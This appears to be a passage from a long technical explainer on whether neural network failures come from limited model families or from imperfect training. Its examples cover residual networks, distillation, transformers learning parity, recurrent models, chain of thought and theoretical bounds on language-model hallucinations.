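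Teachers of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, found that students succeeded most often when the teacher's weight vectors pointed in very different directions and its output weights had mixed signs, and least often when the vectors lay in a narrow cone and the signs were all the same. In one common failure, the bend in a student's ReLU moved outside the range of the data, leaving a unit that was either zero or linear across all the examples. Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly made success more frequent for all the kinds of teacher they tested, whereas switching to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, did not.

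### Deeper networks with higher training error

Nobody knows a perfect set of weights for real photographs, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, needed only a known set that was better than what training returned. Inserting 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged turns a trained 18-layer network into a 34-layer network with exactly the same answers. A ReLU layer can pass its input on unchanged because the values it receives from the previous ReLU layer are never negative, so a weight of 1 from each value to its counterpart reproduces them.

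The lowest training error in the 34-layer family is therefore no higher than the training error of the 18-layer network. Write R̂ for training error, "deep" and "shallow" for the two trained networks, and min R̂ for the lowest training error in the deep family. Then

R̂(deep) − min R̂ ≥ R̂(deep) − R̂(shallow).

The left side is the optimization error measured on the training sample. Whenever the deeper network has the higher training error, the right side is positive and is a lower bound on that optimization error. The argument does not require an estimate of the noise floor or of opt(G). Overfitting cannot explain the higher training error, because overfitting lowers training error.

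He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network had a higher training error throughout training, and its validation error was 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. The gradients were not vanishing, and He and colleagues did not establish the cause.

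The remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of each pair of layers to the pair's output. A pair with zero weights then copies its input, so training doesn't have to learn how to copy. With these connections and no extra parameters, the 34-layer network's validation error fell to 25.03%, against 27.88% for the 18-layer network, and its training error was considerably lower too. The copying argument proves that the plain network was a poor fit without relying on the residual network. The improvement alone would not prove this, because the connections change which functions a network of a given size can compute.

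Residual connections reduced the problem but did not always eliminate it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. The plain 44-layer network had to be trained with a tenth of the initial learning rate used for the others, so slow training may explain part of its higher loss.

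He and colleagues found the opposite kind of poor fit in a very deep network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, a residual network with 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1% but a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a network with 110 layers. The deeper family contains a copy of the 110-layer network, so the extra test error is again poor fit, even though training had succeeded on the sample. They attribute it to overfitting.

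### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) kept a shallow network's design and training inputs but changed the labels. They used TIMIT, a benchmark for phoneme recognition. A network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units had an error of 23.1% after ordinary training, while one with three hidden layers and about as many parameters had 21.9%. One could take this gap as evidence that the shallow family was poorer.

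They then trained a shallow network with 8,000 units to reproduce the scores that a group of nine deep convolutional networks gave to the same 1.1 million training inputs. Its error was 21.6%. This network had an extra linear layer to speed up training, but such a layer can only restrict what a network can represent. So at least 1.5 points of the original 23.1% error came from poor fit. The shallow network's 0.3-point advantage over the deeper network means little on a test set of 24 speakers, but the result removes the evidence that depth was necessary.

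The teacher's scores were easier to learn from than the labels because they cover all 183 possible outputs instead of marking one as correct, and because they can smooth out mislabeled examples. Ba and Caruana also found that shallow networks trained on the original labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate rule. Much of the 1.5 points was therefore probably estimation error.

Their results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. The shallow network needed one convolutional layer, about 70 million parameters and a million extra unlabeled images, and it still had an error of 14.2% against its teachers' 11.0%. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the experiment with a stronger teacher, a group of 16 networks with a test accuracy of 93.8%. They limited the students' size and used an automatic search to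 choose layer widths, learning rates and other settings. The students reached these accuracies:

| Student | 1 million parameters | 31.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best without convolution | 66.8% | 74.3% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Two | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Three | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| Four | 91.3% | 92.6% |

Urban and colleagues concluded that networks for this task must be both deep and convolutional if the number of parameters is limited. Ba and Caruana had a success on speech, but the evidence on images consists of failures, and Urban and colleagues acknowledge that a student can fail because it was inadequately trained. Their careful search makes it more plausible that the students failed because their model families were poor, but it does not prove this.

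The two tasks also differ in ways that could make the same family good for one and poor for the other. The speech inputs were hand-designed features, while the images were raw pixels. A fully connected layer can imitate a convolutional one only by storing a separate copy of its weights for every position. For example, 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a 32 × 32 color image need 1,728 weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has about 201 million, far more than any of the students had. An equally accurate rule might be representable with fewer weights, but the failed runs can't show whether it is.

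Imitation helped on images too. A network with one convolutional layer and 10 million parameters reached 84.6% accuracy when trained on ordinary labels and 87.3% when trained on the teacher's scores, so at least 2.7 points of its error with ordinary labels came from poor fit. The student was still 6.5 points less accurate than its teacher, and that gap could come from poor fit or a poor model family.

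Later work found much better networks without convolution. In *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024), a fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.8% to 73.7% when training mixed its weights with those of a convolutional network. Almost 19 points of its original error were therefore due to poor fit. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, reached 95% with fully connected networks through greater scale and pre-training on other data, so convolution is not necessary for high accuracy on this task. But they changed both the size of the model family and the training, so their result does not show whether 31.6 million parameters would have been enough.

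### Distillation and small language models

Training a student network on a teacher network's outputs is now called distillation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested it with a student of the same design as its teacher, a 56-layer residual network trained on images in 100 classes. The student would have matched the teacher perfectly if it had been given the same weights, but training fell far short of perfect agreement, even with extra images. On handwritten digits, however, a small student agreed with a teacher of the same design on more than 99% of test images.

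The design ruled out a poor model family as the cause of the failure. Stanton and colleagues attributed much of it to the search, because the student disagreed with its teacher even on the images used for distillation. Yet some students that agreed less with the teacher were more accurate on the true labels, so researchers running this kind of experiment have to specify whether the target is the teacher or the true concept.

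In research on language models, "capacity gap" refers to the finding that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) defines the gap as a mismatch in model size or in reasoning style, such as the length of the chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before its answer). The term therefore covers more than a poor model family. The paper accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual evaluations show how much it matters in practice.

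*SOD* (2026) trained a student language model with 0.6 billion parameters on a teacher model's assessment of text the student had written. Replacing a teacher of 4 billion parameters with one of 14 billion lowered the student's average accuracy. The two resulting students belong to the same model family, so the worse one is a poor fit, by the same reasoning as for the 34-layer network. When *SOD* changed the training rule to weight the teacher's signal differently at each step, the larger teacher produced the better student, both at 0.6 billion parameters and at 1.7 billion.

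*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) favors the opposite explanation. In its theory, a small student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that lies in a subspace it can represent, so data that expose other knowledge do not help it. The theorem concerns a simplified classification problem and assumes this restriction. For real language models, the paper attributes failures to knowledge beyond what the student "can represent or optimize", which does not separate the two causes. A drop in accuracy after a change of teacher is not evidence of a limit on what a small model can represent, though small models surely have such limits.

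### Pruned networks and their starting weights

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, varied only the starting weights. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. After repeating this several times, they trained the small subnetwork that remained, both from its initial weights and from new random ones. Both versions had the same connections, so they belonged to the same model family.

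A subnetwork with 21% of the weights of a network for handwritten digits reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast when it started from its original weights as when it started from new ones. It was half a percentage point more accurate at that stage. Much smaller subnetworks still matched the full network's accuracy when they started from their original weights.

Both versions eventually got every training example right, so the difference between them was not a failure to fit the training data. They had fit it in different ways, and one did better on new images. That difference is poor fit, whether we count it as estimation error or optimization error.

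The comparison also somewhat favors the original weights, because the connections to keep were chosen using a training run that started from them. The effect depends on the training settings, too. According to *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021), a 2018 study found no advantage for the original weights at a larger learning rate, and later work confirmed this for deeper networks. Resetting the weights to their values from early in training, rather than to their initial values, restored the advantage. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) notes that subnetworks able to match the full network are not known to exist in general at random initialization, but do exist after the full network has trained briefly.

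Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks with lucky starting weights. That would fit Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which student networks stopped getting stuck when given two extra units. But Livni and colleagues' argument about wide layers doesn't involve such subnetworks, and Frankle and Carbin describe their conjecture as untested.

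### Networks that memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, without changing the network or the training settings. Stochastic gradient descent still fitted the training set perfectly, but the test error was 90%, the same as for guessing among ten classes.

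The family therefore contains members that fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 images, and training can find them. If such a network had a high training error on the true labels, lack of capacity would be an unlikely cause. But the experiment shows only that the family can memorize labels on the sample. It does not show that the family contains a good rule for new images, or that training would find it.

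The 90% test error isn't a sign of poor fit either, because no predictor can do better on labels drawn at random from ten classes. The noise floor is therefore 90%, and the network's excess error is zero even though it memorized every training label. If only half the labels are random, the floor for fresh examples labeled the same way is about 45%, and a network that memorizes the noise can end up with a higher error.

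The result did refute one explanation of why large networks do well on images with real labels, namely that training effectively searches only a simple family. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs the reasoning. If that explanation were right, training error would have to stay close to true error. Random labels force the true error up, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero.

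Memorizing noise can also affect which solution later training reaches. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that first learned random labels and then trained on new images with real labels. Depending on the settings, the first stage helped or hurt the second. It helped when the network had picked up properties of the images, and could hurt when the later layers had become specialized to the random labels.

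## Do transformers fail at simple tasks for lack of expressive power or of training?

Transformers have long had trouble with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Some theorists have explained this by proving that transformers cannot compute parity, and others by arguing that training cannot find weights that compute it. Which explanation applies depends mainly on the number of layers and on whether one set of weights must handle strings of every length.

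### How attention combines the input

A transformer turns each input token into a vector and adds a positional encoding, a second vector that marks the token's place. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each position takes the dot product of its "query" vector with the "key" vector of every position it can attend to. Softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the corresponding "value" vectors. A layer may have several attention heads, which compute separate averages. In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the final position.

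For strings of a fixed length, a single layer can compute parity. If all attention scores are equal, the final position receives the plain average of the n bits, which is t/n when t of them are 1. The feed-forward network can then apply the zigzag formula for parity to t, using one ReLU for each bit. But a language model has to handle inputs of many lengths with the same weights, and a network with a fixed number of ReLUs has too few for this method once the input is long enough. Theorems about parity in transformers therefore usually concern a single set of weights that must work at every length.

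### Why one layer is not enough

The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, n, on every string of n bits. Majority is 1 when more than half of the bits are 1, so a flip can change it only when the count is close to a tie. Its average sensitivity over all strings therefore grows only as √n, and is about 8 for 101 bits.

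Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, so no such transformer computes parity. With one layer, the answer depends only on the attention at the final position. Each head there computes a fraction. Once the last bit is fixed, the numerator and denominator are sums of terms that each depend on at most one bit, so both are linear functions of the bits. The remaining computation is the same at every length, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, and the degree of these polynomials doesn't grow with n. Flipping a bit can change the answer only by changing one of these signs. By a 2014 theorem of Daniel Kane, the sign of such a polynomial changes on average for at most about √n of the n possible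 flips, up to a power of log n.

This bound also implies a minimum error on parity for every transformer in the one-layer family. When flipping one bit leaves the transformer's answer unchanged, the transformer is wrong on exactly one of the two strings, because their parities differ. If its average sensitivity is s, this happens for a share 1 − s/n of all pairs of strings that differ in one bit. Each string belongs to n such pairs, so the transformer gets at least ½(1 − s/n) of all strings wrong. Since s/n shrinks toward zero as the strings get longer, this minimum error approaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

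### A four-layer transformer that counts and looks up

Two layers are enough in principle. David Chiang and Peter Cholak gave a two-layer construction in 2022, but its positional encoding divides each position by the length of the string, which is unavailable in advance to a model that reads from left to right. A later two-layer construction avoids this problem but uses hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of weighting them smoothly, so standard gradient methods can't train it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore built a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention and positional encodings that don't depend on the length.

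Their transformer uses the positions as a lookup table for whether the number of ones is even or odd. The positional encoding includes a mark that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. If a string contains 37 ones, the final position has to put nearly all its attention on position 37. The mark there is −1, so the count is odd.

The hard part is aiming the attention precisely enough. The first layer splits the string into several sparse strings, in which only a small share of the bits are 1, and the later layers compute their parities in parallel. In the second layer, attention gives each 0 a much smaller weight than each 1, so the average depends on 1/t, where t is now the number of 1s in a sparse string. The third layer uses that average to compute a number on the order of n¹⁰, which is large enough to control the scores in the fourth layer. In the fourth layer, the score at position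 t exceeds every other score by an amount on the order of n⁶, so softmax gives almost no weight to the other positions. The last feed-forward network combines the parities of the sparse strings.

Four-layer transformers can therefore represent parity. But some entries of the positional encoding grow as the tenth power of the position, reaching about 10³⁰ at position 1,000. Numbers this large are allowed in a proof, but training is unlikely to find this solution.

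### Solutions that small changes destroy

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) looked for the obstacle in the shape of the loss. Flipping one bit in a string of length n changes an equally weighted average by only 1/n, so on long strings the next layer receives a very weak signal of whether the count is odd or even. Layer normalization, which most transformers include, can amplify this signal because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which greatly enlarges the vector when the standard deviation is very small. A transformer can compute parity this way, but a slight change to the weights then changes the standard deviation and therefore the amplification.

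Hahn and Rofin consider a transformer that computes parity with the answers +1 and −1, and add a small random change to its weights. They prove that, on long enough strings, the average squared change in its output is at least about 1, however small the change to the weights. Always answering 0 would also give an average squared error of 1, so the altered transformer can be about as inaccurate as one that ignores its input. Solutions for parity therefore lie in sharp, isolated minima, which they argue makes them hard for training to find. The theorem requires the width, the number of entries in each vector, to be more than 12 times the number of layers. It gives no useful bound for majority, whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than n.

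Hahn and Rofin also trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on parity at each length from 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of the solutions rose with length and was close to 1 at about 30 bits. For majority, it rose about 28 times more slowly. In runs with 25 bits, the training loss fell to zero at the same time as the sharpness rose steeply. Training can evidently reach these sharp minima on short strings, though Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge. They note that their theorem describes the loss surface, not the path training takes across it, and that it covers only transformers in which every position attends to the whole string.

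Sharpness may also affect which solution training finds when several fit the sample. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings of 10 bits, labeled by a random function, and then used them to label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter minima when fitting them than when fitting the true functions. For a highly sensitive target such as parity, this bias toward less sensitive functions raises the estimation error.

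### What random weights almost never compute

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with random weights in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They proved that, with probability 1, once the input length N is large enough, such a transformer has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its answer unchanged, where D is the width and L is the number of layers. Flipping any bit changes a string's parity, so the weight settings that compute parity at arbitrarily large lengths have zero volume in parameter space.

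The theorem assumes layer normalization without the small constant ε that practical systems add to prevent division by zero. It also requires the transformer to keep a fixed margin between its two answers at every length, and it applies only to long inputs. For 4 layers and a width of 256, it cannot apply when the length N is below 207, because the number of strings it guarantees would be larger than the number of all strings of that length.

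Kövér and colleagues call parity "provably unlearnable" on this basis, but the proof concerns random weights, not gradient descent. It also applies to the function that returns the first bit of the string, which their transformers learned reliably at moderate lengths. Even when a solution takes up no volume in weight space, training can therefore find something close enough to it for the lengths that matter.

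When layer normalization uses an ε above zero, no transformer with bounded weights can represent a function that depends on its input while keeping a fixed margin at every length. The proof requires the vectors inside the network to stay bounded, so it does not contradict the four-layer construction, in which the positional encodings grow with the position. Whether transformers can compute parity on arbitrarily long strings therefore depends on the assumptions about margins and positional encodings.

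### Seven theories and 19 tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of which tasks are easy or hard for transformers. Six concern what a transformer can compute, and the seventh, the sensitivity theory, concerns learning. The paper derives each theory's predictions for 19 tasks, proving new results where the literature had none, and tests the predictions in three experiments.

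In the first experiment, they trained a transformer with 4 layers, 4 heads and a width of 256 separately for each task and each input size n from 8 to 256. They used five training set sizes, from 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random seeds for each. On most tasks, they scaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scored 0% and perfect performance scored 100%. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 25 runs at n = 256 reached 90%. In the second experiment, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning turned off. The last three columns of the table show how many predictions were correct in each experiment.

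| Theory | How it describes a transformer | Parity | Same size (19 tasks) | Larger sizes (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head selects one position | hard | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Circuit of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT | hard | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare a sum to a threshold | easy | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Program that counts earlier symbols | hard | 16 | 13 | 12 |
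| MPC | Many machines exchanging messages in a few rounds | easy | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | easy | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Sensitive functions are hard to learn | hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" for every task | | hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The last row is a baseline, not a theory. TC⁰ and MPC did slightly worse than the baseline in the first experiment, and no theory did as well as it on the language models.

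Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of "hard" were much more accurate than predictions of "easy". In the first experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. They explain that many predictions of "easy" rest on hand-made constructions, which training may not find. Others come from theories that only set an upper limit on what transformers can do, so "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out. The scoring also accounts for part of the difference, because a prediction of "hard" counts as correct whenever training fails, whatever the reason, and 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard.

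The wrong predictions show which features of the family matter. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO predicted that majority would be hard because they model attention as selecting positions, but transformers learned it easily by averaging. C-RASP allows averaging only with equal weights, and it wrongly predicted that transformers could not learn to look up a symbol at a given position. For one type of retrieval task whose difficulty is set by a parameter m, Altabaa and colleagues proved that equal-weight attention needs a width that grows roughly as 2^m, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to m. They found the same gap when they trained both kinds of transformer, which suggests that equal-weight attention is a poor family for retrieval.

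### Parity on eight bits

On parity, the transformer failed even with 8 bits and 65,536 training examples. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each appeared about 256 times in the training set, and the test contained no new strings. Accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five seeds. Too little data would have produced high accuracy on the training examples and low accuracy on new ones.

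Low training accuracy alone could also mean that the family is poor, but the construction for fixed-length strings rules this out. Attention with equal weights gives the count, and each layer's feed-forward network has 1,024 hidden units, far more than it needs to map the nine possible counts to the right answers. The lowest possible training error is therefore zero. The optimization error on the training sample was about 41 to 50 percentage points.

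This result comes from one design and one training recipe. Altabaa and colleagues trained for 2,048 steps of 256 examples at a constant learning rate of 0.001. Hahn and Rofin trained smaller transformers, which learned parity on up to 30 bits, for 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples at a learning rate of 0.0003. They used about 20 times as many examples, as well as a different positional encoding and loss. Together, the experiments show that small transformers can learn parity on short strings, but not which of these differences made the learning possible.

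The cause of the failure at 8 bits is also uncertain. Altabaa and colleagues suspect the sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining it, but its theorem concerns very long strings. Sensitivity also doesn't explain their results on smaller parities. The transformer could not learn to compute the parity of two or three bits at positions named in the input, although the task is easy according to the sensitivity theory. When the positions were the same in every example, the task counted as easy, but with 64 or more bits, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded at each size. Gradients that carry little information about the target may also contribute to the failure.

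Another task shows how much being classed as hard can depend on the transformer's design. The model must track which brackets can legally come next in a balanced string with one type of bracket and no limit on nesting. The standard transformer managed this only up to 64 pairs, so the task was classed as hard. In the second experiment, a transformer with no positional encoding learned the task from strings of at most 32 pairs and handled every tested size up to 256. It did so with one of five seeds in one of the 27 combinations.

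### Addition, graph edges and two hops

In the addition task, the transformer received two n-bit numbers and had to get every bit of their sum right. It succeeded only on short numbers. At larger sizes, accuracy rose with more training data and varied widely between seeds. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign of a learning problem, but the evidence is weaker than for 8-bit parity, because no run at the largest size showed that the model family could represent addition at that size. They mention that others have succeeded on addition with different positional encodings, but changing the encoding changes the model family as well as the training.

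In the simpler edge-existence task, the model reads a list of the connections, or edges, in a graph and then has to say whether one particular edge is on the list. Small transformers failed to learn this when the only label was the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question first and labeled every listed edge by whether it was the one in question. With these changes, the same design solved the task at every graph size except 128 nodes, where the best run scored 87%. They conclude that the original failure was one of learning. Because they changed both the input order and the labels, the result shows that the network can learn such a lookup but not how much of the improvement came from the extra labels.

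Induction tasks test whether a transformer can chain lookups. In the string b c a b d a, the last symbol is a. The previous a is followed by b, so b is the answer after one hop. The previous b is followed by c, so c is the answer after two. Small transformers learned one hop at every string length tested, but learned two hops only for strings of eight symbols and never learned three. Five of the six theories that apply to these tasks predicted that all three would be easy. C-RASP predicted that all three would be hard. It was right about two and three hops, but only because it rules out even one hop, which the transformers learned. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that transformers can represent two hops but have trouble learning them.

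It also matters whether the information is in the model's weights or in the prompt. The transformers that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained to find paths had memorized one large graph in their weights. In an earlier version of the task, each prompt listed a new graph, and transformers failed to learn path-finding even on small graphs.

### A recurrent model that needed a different family

Some families of recurrent models could not represent parity until researchers changed them. A recurrent model reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running state. In the simplest linear version, the state is a single number h, and each token replaces it with a·h + b, where a and b depend on the token. Several recent designs, including Mamba, restricted a to values between 0 and 1.

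With that restriction, the state can't keep track of parity on a long string of ones. Since every token is the same, a and b are the same at each step, and the state moves in one direction or stays where it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so eventually the state stops changing. But the correct answer alternates with each additional 1. If a may be negative, the state can track parity with h starting at 1, b fixed at 0, and a equal to −1 for each 1 and +1 for each 0. The sign of h then gives the parity of the bits read so far.

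Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved the general result in 2025. Larger models replace a with a matrix, whose eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches the state in particular directions. If these are all zero or positive, a linear recurrent model with limited precision cannot track parity at every length, even with several layers. When Grazzi and colleagues allowed eigenvalues between −1 and 1, Mamba and a related design called DeltaNet learned parity and could apply it to strings longer than those in training. No amount of data or training could have made models restricted to zero or positive eigenvalues do this at every length. Hahn and Rofin note that older recurrent models learned parity easily, so the limit does not apply to recurrent models in general.

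### What chain of thought changes

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the input is. With chain of thought, the model generates intermediate text and takes it as input, so each token it generates adds another pass. With enough passes, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation.

Suppose an input lists a long series of shuffles of five cards and asks for their final order. If a standard conjecture in circuit complexity is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer this in one pass for series of every length. With chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cards after each shuffle, so each step requires only the last order and the next shuffle. Even if the weights are the same, using chain of thought changes the predictor that maps inputs to answers,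 and the new predictor belongs to a larger family.

A transformer with a few layers can already represent parity, so chain of thought helps mainly by making training easier. The model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so its sensitivity is 2 regardless of the input's length. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer of width 32 to write these running parities, and the sharpness of its solutions stayed low even at around 300 bits.

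The training data for that experiment included the correct running parities. Like the labels on individual edges, these specified which intermediate results the model should compute. A model that gets feedback only on its final answer has to find useful steps by itself, so training may fail even if each step has low sensitivity.

With reasoning turned off, the five pretrained language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested succeeded robustly only at saying whether all bits in a string were 1 and whether an edge was on a list. As inputs grew, they failed at majority and at looking up a symbol by its position. Small transformers learned both of these tasks, so limits of attention probably don't explain the failures. The cause could instead be the way language models split text into tokens, or training that seldom rewarded such tasks.

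When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5, a model from August 2025, reason at medium effort, it solved most of the tasks, including parity, up to the largest size tested, n = 128. Reasoning didn't change its weights, so the improvement came from the extra passes and the text it wrote between them. The comparison doesn't show whether other weights would have solved these tasks in a single pass.

GPT-5 still failed at addition, at the bracket tasks, and at checking whether the bits at three given positions were all 1. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures largely to the format, which required listing every legal next symbol after each position. On addition, 3% to 25% of GPT-5's responses, depending on the format, reached the token limit before giving an answer. Excluding those responses would have raised its accuracy at some intermediate sizes but would not have changed the conclusion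 for any task.

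## What does the distinction explain about false answers from language models?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered that it didn't know.

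Their paper is the journal version of the 2025 work that listed poor families and poor fits as causes of such errors. It argues that giving valid answers is at least as hard as telling valid answers from false ones. The theory of classification already explains how models fail to tell them apart, and whatever causes those failures should also make models bad at giving valid answers.

### From judging answers to giving them

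Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible responses, not gibberish. Each response r to a prompt c is either valid or erroneous, and "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume the training data contain no errors, so false answers cannot be copies of false text. A language model assigns each response a probability p̂(r | c). Its generation error, err, is the probability that it gives an erroneous response to a random prompt.

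They then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are prompts with responses from the training distribution, labeled valid. The other half are prompts with responses drawn evenly from all the erroneous ones, labeled as errors. A language model becomes a classifier for this problem if we accept a response whenever p̂(r | c) is above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of erroneous responses that any prompt has. Write err_iiv for the share of examples this classifier gets wrong. The main theorem, which is Theorem 1 in the 2025 version and Theorem 2 in the later one, is

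err ≥ 2·err_iiv − k/K − δ.

Here k is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has, so k/K is small when prompts have far more invalid responses than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates a response that the classifier accepts and how often such a response occurs in the training distribution.

Suppose every prompt asks for someone's birthday, the right date is the only valid response, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. K is then 364, and 1/365 is just below the threshold. The classifier rejects everything, so it is wrong on the valid half of the examples and err_iiv is 50%. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true error is 364/365, or 99.726%.

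The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. For a given prompt, an erroneous response that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/K in the model but at most 1/(2K) in the classification problem, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid responses that make up a share q of the training distribution, this adds q/2 to err_iiv. The model must put a probability of at least q − δ on rejected responses. At most k/K of that can go to valid ones, because there are at most k per prompt and each has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest, at least q − k/K − δ, goes to errors.

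Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted responses by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s at s = 1 is δ, apart from its sign. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This reasoning applies only if the model family can make that adjustment, at least approximately. A very poor family may be unable to, in which case δ could stay large and the bound could be weak.

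A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model puts all its probability on a response that is rare in the training data, so δ is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore applies mainly to pretrained models, before further training changes how often they decline to answer.

### The bound for a poor family

Let G be the family of all classifiers that one language-model design can produce by varying its parameters and the threshold. No member of G has an error below opt(G), the best-in-family error on Is-It-Valid, so

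err ≥ 2·opt(G) − k/K − δ.

If the best classifier in G had the same 39.2% error as the best line on the disc, every calibrated model of that design would give false answers at a rate of at least 78.4% minus the small term k/K.

For multiple-choice questions with C options, one correct answer and no way to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on calibration:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G).

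This is Theorem 3 in the 2025 version and Theorem 4 in the later one. The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that the classifier accepts each response with a probability equal to the one the model gives it. Correct answers make up half of the examples. The classifier rejects them with an average probability of err, which contributes err/2 to its mistakes. The other half are wrong answers. For each prompt, the C − 1 wrong options share the probability of a wrong answer, so the classifier accepts a randomly drawn one with an average probability of err/(C − 1). Altogether, the average classification error is

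½·err·(1 + 1/(C − 1)) = err·C/(2(C − 1)).

At least one threshold does no worse than this average, so opt(G) is at most the average, and rearranging gives the theorem. With four options and an opt(G) of 50%, the error is at least 75%, the same as for random guessing.

Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, illustrate the bound. They predict each word from the two words before it. Suppose the prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", both equally common, and the possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the classifier must treat "her mind" the same way after either one, which is right for one prompt and wrong for the other. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(G) is 50%. With C = 2, the theorem gives an error of at least 50%.

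If the model gives "her mind" a probability of q, its error is 1 − q after the first prompt and q after the second. The average is 50% whatever q is, so no amount of training text would lower it. To reach the pronoun, a model would need the eight preceding words, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10³² possible eight-word sequences. The larger family of models that use eight words of context contains a good model, but learning it by counting sequences would take an impossible amount of data.

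### Poor fit has no bound of its own

The bound with opt(G) covers only poor model families. Poor fit enters the main theorem through err_iiv, the classification error of the trained model. Part of the gap between err_iiv and opt(G) may also come from the threshold, which the theorem fixes at 1/K while G allows any value.

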